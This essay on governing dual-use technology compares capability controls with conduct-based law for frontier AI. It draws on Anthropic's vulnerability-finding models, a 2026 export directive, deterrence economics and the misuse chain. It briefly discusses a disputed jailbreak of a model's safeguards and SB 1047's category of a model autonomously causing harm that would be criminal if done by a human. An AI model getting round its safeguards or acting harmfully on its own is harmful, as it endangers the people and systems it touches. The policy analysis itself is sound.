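# Controlling capabilities or punishing conduct: how dual-use technology has been governed, and what it means for frontier AI models

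## What is the difference between controlling a capability and punishing conduct?

Dual-use technology serves both legitimate and harmful ends. A government that wants to prevent the harm can regulate the technology, or leave it alone and punish the people who misuse it. Capability-based governance limits who may develop, hold, sell or obtain a capability, whatever they intend to do with it. Conduct-based governance prohibits harmful acts, whatever tool the offender used, and applies only once somebody acts or attempts to act. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, is largely conduct-based because most of its offences depend on whether a person was authorized to enter a computer or part of it.

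Some programs find vulnerabilities in other programs. A vulnerability is a mistake in code that lets an outsider do something the owner never meant to allow, and anyone who learns of it can repair it or exploit it. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report from May, states that the company and its roughly fifty partners found more than ten thousand serious ones in about a month. One vulnerability the model found was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that runs on billions of devices. The model also built an exploit for it that an attacker could have used to forge the certificate of a bank's website and put up a convincing fake.

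A capability-based rule would restrict the program itself. The government might require a licence to train, sell or export it, or limit it to buyers whom officials have vetted. A hospital's security team would then have to qualify before using it to check the hospital's own systems. Under a conduct-based rule, both the security team and a thief could get the program immediately, but the thief would face prosecution for breaking into somebody's computer or trying to.

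Both treatments have real counterparts. Anthropic's web page *Project Glasswing* describes a release of Mythos Preview limited to launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and about forty other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The limit was the company's choice rather than a law, but it works like a capability control. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, took the opposite course with the flaw-finding programs it had paid seven teams to build. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that in the final round of its contest, the programs found 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities the organizers had planted and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The day it announced the results, DARPA released four of the programs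 as open-source software and promised the other three within weeks. Anyone can download them, but using them to break into computers is still illegal.

The comparison is loose. DARPA's scoring rewarded quick patches. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had also donated credits for their language models to the teams, so a download may well not include the models that did much of the work.

### Terms

"Dual-use" has a narrower sense in export law than in ordinary talk about technology. An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before an item, software or know-how goes to a foreign country or person. The US agency that runs most such controls defines the term in Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (2013), where EAR stands for the Export Administration Regulations: a dual-use item has civil applications as well as applications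 in terrorism, warfare or weapons of mass destruction. The European Union's definition, as EUR-Lex, its legal database, summarizes it, covers items, including software and technology, that people can use for both civil and military purposes. Software that sends convincing fake emails shows the gap between the senses. Security firms use it to train office staff and fraudsters use it to steal passwords, so it is dual-use in the broad sense, though no army need take an interest. The broad sense is the one that matters here except where export law is the subject. (Even there the label does not mark the limits of the law, since the US regulations also reach purely civilian items.)

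Software is general-purpose when its harmful and legitimate uses rely on the same functions, so a developer cannot cleanly remove one use and keep the other. Mythos Preview is an example. Anthropic attributes its strength in cybersecurity to its broader skill at coding, because a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find the weak points in it.

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at its time, so a model loses that status as better ones arrive. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, are publicly available. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps and uses software tools with little human direction. This definition of an agent is a working one, as the law has not yet settled on its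 own. *Center for Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, cites two bills from summer 2026 whose definitions differ significantly, the federal AI AGENT Act and California's SB 1106.

A jailbreak, meaning a method of getting round the safeguards a developer has put on a model, was behind a dispute in June 2026 over two later Anthropic models. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two shared one underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards, and released Mythos 5 more narrowly with some of those safeguards lifted. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to keep both from foreign nationals. Anthropic understood the reason to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. In a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration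 Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, it said the supposed jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. This is one side's account. If it is accurate, the case is a clear example of the difficulty with general-purpose software, because the request that alarmed the government was one a conscientious programmer might make on any working day.

Mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind", is the state of mind that a crime requires, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. Conduct law depends heavily on it because the same keystrokes may be a security test or a criminal break-in. Capability rules depend on it much less, so an exporter who ships a controlled item without a licence can owe a civil penalty without intending any harm.

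### Where the law can intervene

A rule can apply at several points between the development of a dangerous capability and the injury it causes. Someone develops the capability. Someone possesses it, transfers it to others, or lets others use it without handing it over. Then a user attempts something harmful, and the attempt may succeed. The table gives one real rule for each point.

| Point | Example of a rule | Does the person's purpose matter? |
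|---|---|---|
| Development | US law (18 U.S.C. 175c) makes it a crime to engineer or synthesize smallpox virus without federal authority | No |
| Possession | EU Regulation 2019/1148 bars members of the public from holding restricted ingredients of explosives, such as strong hydrogen peroxide, unless a national authority licenses them | Only when officials decide on a licence |
| Transfer | EU Regulation 2021/821 requires an authorization for the export of listed dual-use items | Only when officials decide on the authorization |
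| Access | The US Commerce Department's directive of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models | No; nationality decided |
| Attempt | The CFAA punishes attempted hacking as well as completed hacking | Yes |
| Harm | The CFAA punishes anyone who intentionally damages a computer by sending it malicious code | Yes |

AI models have widened the difference between transferring a technology and giving access to it. A company that ships a machine abroad transfers it, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can give foreign customers access while sending them only the model's answers. The June directive covered both transfer and access. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes it as a letter notifying Anthropic that it needed a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer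 of the models to a foreign person, including its own employees. The briefing calls the extension of export controls to models and to the provision of access unprecedented. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic saw no way to comply except by switching off both models for every customer. The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The directive's exact terms were hard to judge from outside at first because the government had not disclosed the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) pointed out.

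Anthropic could switch the models off because it had kept their parameters. If it had published them, as the developer of an open-weight model does, the order would not have affected anyone who already had a copy. How a model is released therefore determines which of the points in the table a government can still use. After publication, a government has no control over access and almost none over transfer, but the rules on attempt and harm work as well as they did before.

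### Target and timing

Rules that control a capability are easy to confuse with rules that punish conduct, because handling a capability is itself an act, and people can go to prison for exporting something illegally. A simple way to tell them apart is to keep the act the same and change the object involved. A firm that ships a controlled chip without the required licence breaks the law, but it would usually have done nothing wrong if it had shipped oranges to the same buyer by the same route, so the rule controls a capability. A law against breaking into a hospital's records punishes conduct, because the offence is the same whether the intruder used a frontier model or guessed a password.

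The distinction between capability and conduct is also different from the distinction between acting before harm and acting after it, although people often treat them as the same. Rules against conduct can work before harm occurs. Attempt liability lets the police arrest an intruder who has not yet damaged anything, and legislators set penalties partly in the hope of deterring offenders. Capability rules can come late. By Anthropic's account, the June directive forced the recall of a model that it had already deployed to hundreds of millions of people. An agency can also use a capability control to respond to past harm, by withdrawing a licence after the holder has misused it.

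### Rules on uses and rules on acts

The distinction that causes the most trouble in debates about AI is between rules on how people use a technology in a given sector and technology-neutral rules on what people do. Both forbid acts, so both look conduct-based. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, separates them in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a May 2024 post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional that describes three levels of regulation. Model-level regulation requires formal oversight and approval of frontier models, and is capability-based in the sense used here. Use-level regulation sets rules for each application, such as AI in classrooms, police departments or insurance companies. Conduct-level regulation relies on existing law against fraud, theft and murder, whatever the means, and amends that law where AI makes new crimes possible. Ball favours the conduct level.

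Ball took his example from that day's news. OpenAI had just presented GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation in real time. During the demonstration, a researcher pointed his phone's camera at his own face and asked the model to guess his emotional state, which it did. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, prohibits selling, putting into service or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Ball wondered whether ChatGPT was now unlawful in European schools and offices, because any user could ask it the same question. He saw no obvious reason why software should not be allowed to read a person's mood from their face, since people may lawfully do so.

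A rule applies to a use of technology, rather than to conduct in general, if the act it forbids would be allowed without the machine. Article 5 is such a rule. A manager who personally watches staff for signs of anger does not breach it, but one who has an AI system watch them through webcams does. A technology-neutral rule would address what the manager did next, such as dismissing someone on discriminatory grounds, and it would apply however the manager had formed the impression.

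The example needs some qualification under European law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, a series of posts on the Act's prohibitions, explains that the ban covers only inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices, not guesses about mood from written text. The Act also leaves out purely personal, non-professional activity, which would seem to protect a student who asks a phone about her own expression. The German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, gives rather different examples in *Prohibited practices*: call centres that track their employees' anger by webcam and voice recognition, and systems that monitor the attention of students or teachers.

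Those cases also suggest an answer to Ball's comparison with human observers. The forum traces the ban mainly to the imbalance of power in workplaces and schools, where the person being observed can hardly refuse, and to doubts about whether the technology works reliably. A friend who reads your face has no such power over you. One may still prefer a neutral rule about what employers may do to workers, but the European rule is less arbitrary than the example alone suggests.

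Ball's worry about general-purpose systems is better founded. The Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear whether the ban covers a system that infers emotions only as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcription tool that also detects moods. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines apply the Article 5 prohibitions to general-purpose systems. The forum reads them as also making providers responsible for not marketing systems that are "reasonably likely" to behave or be used in a prohibited way. A company that sells a model with thousands of possible uses would have to guess which of them regulators consider likely.

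Ball wrote in reply to Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Hammond had argued that rules based on use or risk often reach much further than rules about a specific technology, and had cited the EU's Act as proof. A commenter under the post, evidently Hammond, accepts the distinction between use and conduct and agrees that conduct rules would be better than the European approach. But he objects that this doesn't answer the case for overseeing frontier developers, whom a government could identify by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. The objection is sound, because an argument against rules on uses is not an argument against rules on capabilities. Someone could reject the European approach and still want a licence for the largest models.

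### Mixed laws

Many laws combine the two approaches. In California it is a misdemeanor to carry a lock pick or a crowbar with intent to break into a building. A locksmith and a burglar may own identical picks, but only the burglar commits the offence, even before he attempts a break-in. This is a tool offence, a crime of making, selling or holding a tool. Legislators usually tie such offences to the tool's main purpose or the holder's intent. The California offence applies at possession, as a capability rule does, but the prosecutor must prove mens rea, in this case the intent to break in, from whatever evidence exists at that stage. Several countries have similar offences for hacking software.

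Export law mainly controls capabilities, but some of its rules depend far more on the exporter's knowledge than on the item. US regulations require a licence even for ordinary goods that could otherwise be exported freely, if the exporter knows that they are going to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme. The European AI law contains both kinds of rule in separate chapters. Article 5 prohibits particular practices, and later articles set requirements for whole classes of "high-risk" systems.

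Private developers draw similar lines. Through its Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic lets security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards, provided that their purpose is legitimate, such as vulnerability research or testing a client's defences. The company controls the capability, but it grants access based on what applicants intend to do, which it has to judge before they have done anything.

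## When is it better to prevent misuse than to punish it?

A court has an easier task than a company that vets applicants, because the court can examine an act that has already happened. But punishment protects victims mainly by deterring people, so the case for waiting until misuse occurs depends on how well the threat of punishment works and what happens when it fails.

### When a threat of punishment works

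Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, gave economists their standard account of deterrence. He assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. Criminals need not have unusual motives, then, only unusual costs and benefits. Suppose an offence brings an income Y (Becker counts psychic rewards as well as money), the punishment is equivalent to losing f, and the probability of conviction is p. The offender's expected utility is

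pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y),

where U measures how much he values a given income. Raising either p or f makes the offence less attractive.

It is less obvious whether to raise the chance of conviction or the severity of the penalty. A risk-neutral offender, who cares only about the average result, is deterred as much by a 1% chance of losing $500,000 as by a 10% chance of losing $50,000. Police and courts cost money, while a larger fine costs society almost nothing, so the cheapest policy against such offenders would be to catch very few and fine them heavily. Becker saw two problems with this. Judges and juries may be reluctant to convict when the penalty is very harsh. Offenders also seem to respond more to the likelihood of conviction than to the severity of the punishment, which in his framework means that they like risk. He cited estimates from US state data on seven felonies, including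 burglary and car theft, in which the probability usually had the larger effect. Hackers may not respond as offenders did in the 1960s, but if they do, longer sentences are a poor substitute for more arrests.

Becker looked for the policy that minimizes society's total loss from crime, rather than one that abolishes crime. The total includes the harm from offences, the effort of catching offenders, and the punishments themselves (a prison is expensive to run, whereas a fine only transfers money). That policy leaves some offences unpunished. So even if many hackers escape, that alone does not refute a system that relies on punishment. We also need to know whether the loss from stopping them some other way would be smaller than the harm they do.

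### What a new tool does to deterrence

Becker's formula has no separate terms for the chance that an attempt fails or for the cost of making it. Both matter when a new tool arrives, so the version here adds them and treats the attacker as risk-neutral. His expected payoff is

sG − c − pF,

where s is his success rate, G the gain from a successful attack, c the cost of each attempt, p the probability of punishment and F the punishment in money terms. Every figure in the example is invented.

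The attacker hopes to steal $50,000 from a firm and risks a punishment equivalent to $500,000. Working by hand, he succeeds one time in ten, spends $8,000 worth of time and equipment on each attempt, and has a 1% chance of punishment. His payoff is

0.1 × $50,000 − $8,000 − 0.01 × $500,000 = −$8,000,

so he leaves the firm alone. Then he obtains a program that finds the firm's weak points for him. His success rate rises to 0.3, his cost falls to $500, and the payoff becomes

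0.3 × $50,000 − $500 − 0.01 × $500,000 = +$9,500.

The attack is now profitable, although the law has not changed and the police are as diligent as before. For punishment alone to deter him, p must reach 2.9%, where the expected punishment of $14,500 equals the expected profit.

Before he had the tool, the threat of punishment wasn't needed to deter him. Even without it, he would have lost $3,000 per attempt on average, because the work was difficult and usually failed. When a crime is this difficult, a low conviction rate can seem adequate for years, because most of the deterrence comes from the difficulty. Once the tool removes that difficulty, deterrence depends entirely on the law.

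Punishment is only one remedy. The table gives the value of each number at which the attacker would break even, with the other numbers kept at the tool's values.

| Number | With the tool | Break-even value | What might change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of punishment, p | 1% | 2.9% | More investigators, better tracing |
| Punishment, F | $500,000 | $1.45 million | Heavier sentences |
| Success rate, s | 30% | 11% | Patches and other defences |
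| Cost of an attempt, c | $500 | $10,000 | Controls that make the tool hard to get |

Conduct law changes p and F, while a capability control changes c. If the control keeps the tool from the attacker entirely, he is back to his original loss of $8,000. The success rate depends largely on the defenders, who may want the same tool to find their weak points first. A control that also denies them the tool can therefore lose some of its benefit.

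Raising the probability of conviction, p, gets harder as attacks multiply. Becker's simplest measure of the work of police and courts is the number of offences times the probability of conviction. At 1,000 attacks a year, a 1% rate requires ten convictions. If cheap tools raise the number of attacks to 5,000, a 2.9% rate requires 145 convictions, at least until potential attackers recognise the higher risk and attacks decline.

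The calculation also assumes a separate punishment for each attack. Suppose instead that the attacker uses the program against a hundred firms before he is caught, and that the maximum punishment is still equivalent to $500,000. His expected profit before punishment is $1.45 million. Even if he is certain to be punished, he comes out $950,000 ahead unless the court can also recover the money. Speed matters here as much as certainty, because an arrest after the fifth attack would have left him with a heavy loss.

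### When the state should act

Becker asked how hard to look for offenders and how severely to punish them. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, asked whether the state should wait for harm before acting. His paper *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compared lawsuits after an accident with safety rules before it. He argued that the choice depends on whether the authorities or private parties know more about the risk, whether the wrongdoer could pay for the harm, whether the wrongdoer might avoid being sued, and how much each system costs to administer. He concluded that liability is better suited to ordinary accidents, and regulation to serious hazards to health and the environment.

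Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, extended the comparison to criminal law, injunctions and corrective taxes, and classified them partly by when the state steps in. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, gives the fullest version, with examples. The state can prevent an act, for example by fencing a reservoir so that nobody can pollute it. It can penalize the act whether or not harm follows, for example by fining a hotel that has no sprinklers even though there has been no fire. Or it can wait for the harm and make the person responsible pay. For hacking, the equivalents are withholding the tool, prosecuting the attempted intrusion, and prosecuting or suing over the damage. Whether a measure is prevention or punishment depends on what one counts as the act. Shavell observes that stopping a man who brandishes a gun also prevents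 him from shooting it. Similarly, a tool offence punishes possession in order to prevent a burglary.

The four factors do not all favour the same answer for hacking. Knowledge mostly favours waiting for misuse and punishing it. If officials cannot tell which gun owners will threaten somebody, Shavell reasons, it may be best to allow people to carry guns and punish those who brandish them. Officials similarly struggle to tell a security tester from a thief when both request the same program. Prevention may be better when the state knows more than the public does, as in Shavell's example of an insecticide that the state, but not its users, knows to cause cancer. The state might ban it, although it could also just warn people. A warning makes farmers careful with a dangerous insecticide, but it may encourage deliberate harm, because thieves who learn that a model is good at breaking into banks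 have a reason to buy it.

The case for preventing misuse is stronger when offenders have little to lose or are hard to find, because penalties then do little to deter them. Shavell explains much of criminal law by these two factors. Car thieves tend to be poor and usually get away with it, so fines would be a weak deterrent. The state instead uses prison, punishes attempts, and forbids people to carry certain concealed weapons. Hackers who work from another country under false names are harder to find than most car thieves. AI developers, by contrast, have known addresses and substantial assets, which is part of the case for holding them strictly liable (liable without proof of fault).

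Administrative cost can favour either prevention or punishment. Punishing people only after they cause harm saves a great deal of work, because most dangerous behaviour harms nobody. Shavell guesses that courts would face at least a thousand times as many cases if they had to deal with every careless act that might have led to a lawsuit. But prevention can be cheaper when a simple barrier works. Fencing a reservoir costs less than posting police around it, whereas putting a police officer in every car to prevent bad driving would be absurd. A developer can restrict access to a model while it stays on the developer's own servers, but not after publishing it.

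Punishing a dangerous act whether or not it causes harm is a middle course between preventing the act and waiting for harm. Shavell illustrates its advantage with a person who would gain 50 from an act that has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the state fines him only when harm occurs, he has a one-in-ten chance of being fined, so a fine can deter him only if he has at least 500 to lose. If the state instead imposes a fine of 100 for every such act, it can deter anyone with as little as 50 to lose. This is a good argument for punishing attempted hacking, but it assumes that the state notices every attempt. If it notices only one in ten, a fine can again deter only those with at least 500 to lose, and failed intrusions are easy to miss because the victim has lost nothing.

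In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that either liability or regulation might do better alone, but using both is generally best. He later gave the example of a restaurant. Regulation can require sprinklers because an inspector can easily see them and few people doubt they are worth having. Nobody can keep watch over the oily rags in the restaurant's cupboards, so the law relies on the threat of a lawsuit to make the owner careful. For software, this would mean restricting what officials can define and check, and leaving the rest to the courts. Shavell calls much of his 2003 discussion "frankly conjectural", and he suspects that existing regulation already requires more knowledge than regulators have.

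### The misuse chain

In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023), Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell of the Centre for the Governance of AI consider the same choice for AI models. The paper defines misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, which excludes accidents. It describes a "misuse chain" with three stages. In the first, someone acquires the capability to cause harm, which usually combines an AI model with other things, such as chemicals or convincing social media accounts. In the second, they misuse it, and the harm reaches people by some route, such as an email that an employee opens. In the third, others respond by punishing the person or changing the rules. Society can intervene at each stage, by limiting capabilities, mitigating the harm, or responding to it. Prosecution is part of the last stage, even when the attempt failed.

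Measures taken before misuse can make punishment afterwards more effective. If a developer logs what its model produces and for whom, investigators with a warrant can trace the culprit, even though the log itself doesn't stop anyone. In terms of the invented example, the log raises p and leaves c almost unchanged. Measures like this remove much of the apparent conflict between controlling capabilities and punishing conduct, but they are of little use once people run the model on their own machines.

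Anderljung and Hazell argue that restrictions on capabilities tend to be blunt because whoever applies them must do so long before any harm, without the relevant facts. A filter that screens only the text of a question about hacking a network often cannot distinguish a criminal from a hired tester, whereas a prosecutor can investigate who asked and why. This leads to what Anderljung and Hazell call the "misuse-use tradeoff", in which nearly every attempt to stop bad uses also hinders good ones. The losses can extend beyond the blocked users. If fear of misuse keeps academics from using the best models, for example, society learns less about those models' faults.

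To weigh the two sides, Anderljung and Hazell multiply two ratios. The first compares the total harm of the misuses with the total benefit of the legitimate uses. The second, which they call targetedness, compares how much the restriction reduces each. (Their text puts this second fraction the other way up from their equation, but their argument requires misuse on top.) If H is the harm, B the benefit, m the share of misuse that the restriction stops and u the share of legitimate use that it costs, the product is (H/B) × (m/u). It exceeds 1 when mH is greater than uB. Adding the administrative cost K, which they mention but leave out of the equation, gives a simple test. A restriction is worthwhile if

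mH > uB + K.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that misuse of a coding model causes $200 million of harm a year and its legitimate use is worth $1 billion. A blunt restriction would require every user to get a licence, while a targeted one would vet only customers who ask for working exploits. Each would cost $10 million a year to run.

| | Blunt restriction | Targeted restriction |
|---|---|---|
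| Share of misuse stopped, m | 60% | 40% |
| Share of legitimate use lost, u | 30% | 2% |
| Harm prevented, mH | $120 million | $80 million |
| Benefit lost, uB | $300 million | $20 million |
| Administrative cost, K | $10 million | $10 million |
| Net result | −$190 million | +$50 million |

The targeted restriction is a much better policy even though it stops less misuse, so comparing the two policies only by the number of attacks they prevent would lead to the wrong choice.

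### Three conditions for restricting a capability

Anderljung and Hazell argue that limits on a capability are warranted when measures at other stages are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to intervene. Each condition corresponds to part of the test. The first means that H should include only the harm that remains after defenders and police have done what they can. If better patching and more arrests reduced H from $200 million to $60 million, the targeted restriction would prevent $24 million of harm at a cost of $30 million, so it would no longer be worthwhile. Anderljung and Hazell give nuclear weapons as an example of the opposite case, because defence against them is difficult and retaliation risks escalation, which leaves non-proliferation.

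A restriction that burdens many legitimate users can be justified if the misuse it prevents is harmful enough. In the example, requiring a licence for everyone becomes worthwhile once annual harm exceeds about $517 million. A broad restriction can also be justified when the technology has negligible benefits, as with DeepNude, an application built to remove the clothes from pictures of people. Anderljung and Hazell add that severe harm justifies spending more on designing a restriction so that it affects fewer legitimate users. For the third condition, they favour measures that barely affect legitimate use, such as invisible watermarks in a model's output or closer scrutiny of users who repeatedly make suspicious-looking requests.

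Two of the paper's cases show how much the answer depends on the kind of misuse. In 2021 two researchers took a drug-discovery program that normally penalized toxic molecules and changed it to reward them. Within a few hours, running on a 2015 laptop, it produced a list of more than 40,000 toxins, some of them predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Defence against chemical attack is hard, punishment comes too late for the victims, and most people looking for medicines have no use for a list of poisons. A filter on the most toxic results, with an approval process for researchers who need them, would therefore block little legitimate use. Even in this case, according to the paper, controls on chemical synthesis and materials probably matter more than controls on the software.

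Spear phishing, in which an attacker sends tailored messages to trick a particular person into revealing secrets, is a much worse candidate for restrictions on the model. The fraudulent email may read just like a marketing email, so a filter strict enough to catch it would obstruct ordinary business, and a determined attacker could probably retrain a model to write such messages anyway. Anderljung and Hazell recommend logging suspicious requests, but they suspect that better screening of incoming mail may do the most good. Searching for software vulnerabilities is similar because defenders and intruders want the same answer from the model. It differs in how much harm a single success can do, so the test cannot settle the matter without figures for that harm.

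### Where the models are weak

Nobody has reliable figures for p, m or u. Undetected attacks are not counted, so measured arrest and conviction rates are at best a rough guide to p, and attackers respond to the risk they believe they run rather than the actual risk. Estimates of m and u are no better, and Anderljung and Hazell list them among the subjects for future research. Small errors in these figures can change the answer. The targeted restriction in the example is worthwhile only if it prevents less than 7% of legitimate use, and an official probably could not say with confidence whether the true figure was 2% or 10%. The test is more useful for finding out which number a disagreement depends on than for settling the disagreement.

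This problem is worse for catastrophic harm. Suppose misuse of a model might cause a $1 trillion disaster, and consider only that harm. If the chance is one in ten thousand each year, the expected annual harm H is $100 million, and the targeted restriction is worthwhile because it prevents $40 million of harm at a cost of $30 million. If the chance is one in a million, H is $1 million, and the restriction costs far more than the harm it prevents. An official could not tell from past disasters which estimate is right. Punishment is also at its weakest here, because no offender could pay for such harm and no sentence would undo it. If the harm from misuse would be permanent and a restriction could be reversed, there is a reason to restrict first and relax later. That reason is weaker when the restriction may also do permanent damage, for instance by keeping a hospital from finding a flaw before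 an attacker does.

Attackers can switch to other tools, so the m in the test should exclude misuse that moves elsewhere. If half of the attackers blocked by the targeted restriction find a substitute, m falls from 40% to 20%, and the restriction barely passes. If three-quarters do, it fails. The supply of substitutes from abroad (foreign availability) is therefore often decisive. Legitimate users can switch too, which lowers u, though they may be less willing than criminals to use a stolen copy. Punishment can also displace crime. Becker noted that the number of offences of one kind depends partly on the penalties for others, so a campaign against hacking might produce more telephone fraud.

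States are a harder case still. An intelligence officer who breaks into foreign computers on his government's orders has little to fear from a foreign court while he stays at home, so p is close to zero. Money is also a poor measure of what his government gains, and it may accept costs that would deter a thief. Anderljung and Hazell say the US restricted exports of AI chips to China partly because it believed it could not intervene at a later stage. The difficulty of intervening later is a good reason to consider a restriction, but it does not show that the restriction will work. A large state has the engineers to build a substitute and the spies to steal one, so m may be nearly as low as p. Against such an attacker, the most dependable measure may be to lower s by repairing vulnerabilities before he reaches them.

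## What is the argument for relying on conduct law?

Nobody has the numbers needed to weigh the misuse a restriction prevents against the legitimate use it blocks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue against trying in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say that estimates of AI risk are based on neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, so forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no damage, whichever forecast turns out to be right. The argument for conduct law also tries to avoid relying on such forecasts. It has six premises, though few of its supporters rely on all of them.

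| | Premise | What it rests on | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most of the misuse people fear is already a crime | Law in general | Offenders whom punishment does not deter, or harm with no human offender |
| 2 | Harm depends on the user and the setting, which a model cannot see | Law in general, and what models can observe | Capabilities with few harmless uses |
| 3 | Defenders need the same capability as attackers | Facts about AI | Attackers who gain more from it, or gain sooner |
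| 4 | Controls burden the law-abiding and miss criminals | Law in general, and how fast rivals copy a model | A small number of makers and slow copying |
| 5 | Thresholds age quickly | Facts about AI | A measure that keeps pace with the technology |
| 6 | Control of software invites arbitrary power and conflicts with free speech | Law in general | Narrow statutes and courts that enforce their limits |

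If the premises hold, a government should not restrict the models themselves, but should prosecute people who misuse them and help everyone else defend themselves. Some of the premises are about law in general and would apply equally to crowbars and printing presses, while those about AI could be true this year and false next year.

### Who holds it

Dean Ball made an early version of the argument in February 2024 in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, which attacked SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models responsible for dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan's later *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) favours regulating large developers as companies. The International Center for Law and Economics made a similar case to NIST, the US standards agency, which had drafted guidance on the misuse of "dual-use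 foundation models". The center wants rules that respond to observed harms. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put the argument most bluntly in a May 2026 Fortune essay, *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*. He points out that everyone is capable of crime and that society punishes the act.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and has campaigned for the same position. Fortune (2024) credited it with a "winning crusade" against SB 1047. The first of the firm's nine proposals in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* (2025) is to punish harmful uses of AI. Stoica also has a stake, as a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Anyscale. These interests are a good reason to check the argument's factual premises, but they don't make its reasoning wrong.

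Hardly any of these people want criminal law alone. Stoica would keep pre-release testing as a baseline, a16z suggests that a federal office test models for weapons-related capabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements and incident reporting. Stoica's comparison with people also proves less than he wants. Punishment works on people because they have something to lose, which a model does not, so any deterrent must reach its user or developer. Two of his own examples of well-governed human activity, driving and medicine, also require a licence before anyone starts.

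### Existing crimes and existing duties

As introduced, SB 1047 defined a "hazardous capability" as one that would make certain harms much easier to cause. These harms included weapons that cause mass casualties, and at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model acting on its own. Before training a model, a developer would have had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that it could "reasonably exclude" such a capability, or else accept strict controls. Ball replied that all these harms are already illegal and that governments already spend heavily on policing them. a16z's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* argues that if prosecutors lack the skill to bring AI cases, legislatures should pay to train them.

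Ball's reply does not fit one item on the bill's list, autonomous conduct by a model that "would violate the Penal Code if undertaken by a human". The drafters presumably added the condition about a human because a model cannot commit a crime. When no human ordered the act, there may be nobody to convict under existing law, so the first premise is much safer for misuse than for what AI agents do unprompted.

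Illegality also does little to stop an offender who expects to escape punishment. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the fullest early case for controls, started from this problem. It argued that criminals, terrorists and hostile states are harder to regulate than companies, so the state should set safety standards for developers before a dangerous model reaches such people. It considered requiring licences to deploy frontier models and perhaps to develop them. The 24 contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so the industry had interests on the side of controls as well. The paper addressed a future danger, since its contributors thought no model then in use could severely threaten public safety.

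Existing law already applies to developers to some extent. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* defends a later version of SB 1047, arguing that tort law already requires developers to take reasonable care and that the bill mostly clarified what this meant. Negligence law is also conduct law, so relying on existing law doesn't settle whose conduct it should govern. ICLE accepts that developers may owe a duty of care. But it wants courts to place liability on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, and doubts that this will always be the developer.

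The Foundation for American Innovation's *California's Push to Regulate AI Goes Too Far* cites the case of MafiaBoy, a Canadian teenager who disrupted Yahoo, eBay and Amazon in 2000. He used a personal computer, but prosecuting Microsoft for the attacks would have been ludicrous. The comparison works if a frontier model contributes no more to a crime than an ordinary PC does, which is an empirical question.

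### The marginal-risk test

The marginal-risk test measures what a model adds to what an attacker could already do with a search engine, an existing hacking tool or an older model. Suppose a criminal can break into 10 firms out of 100 with existing tools and 12 with a new model. The model's marginal risk is the two extra break-ins rather than all twelve. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), a16z partner Martin Casado proposes basing AI policy on this test. Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended it earlier that year in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*.

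The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency that studied open-weight models, offers a more exact version. ICLE explains with approval that the NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if three conditions hold: open models pose more of it than closed models, dual-use models pose more of it than other technologies, and future models add to what models already available make possible.

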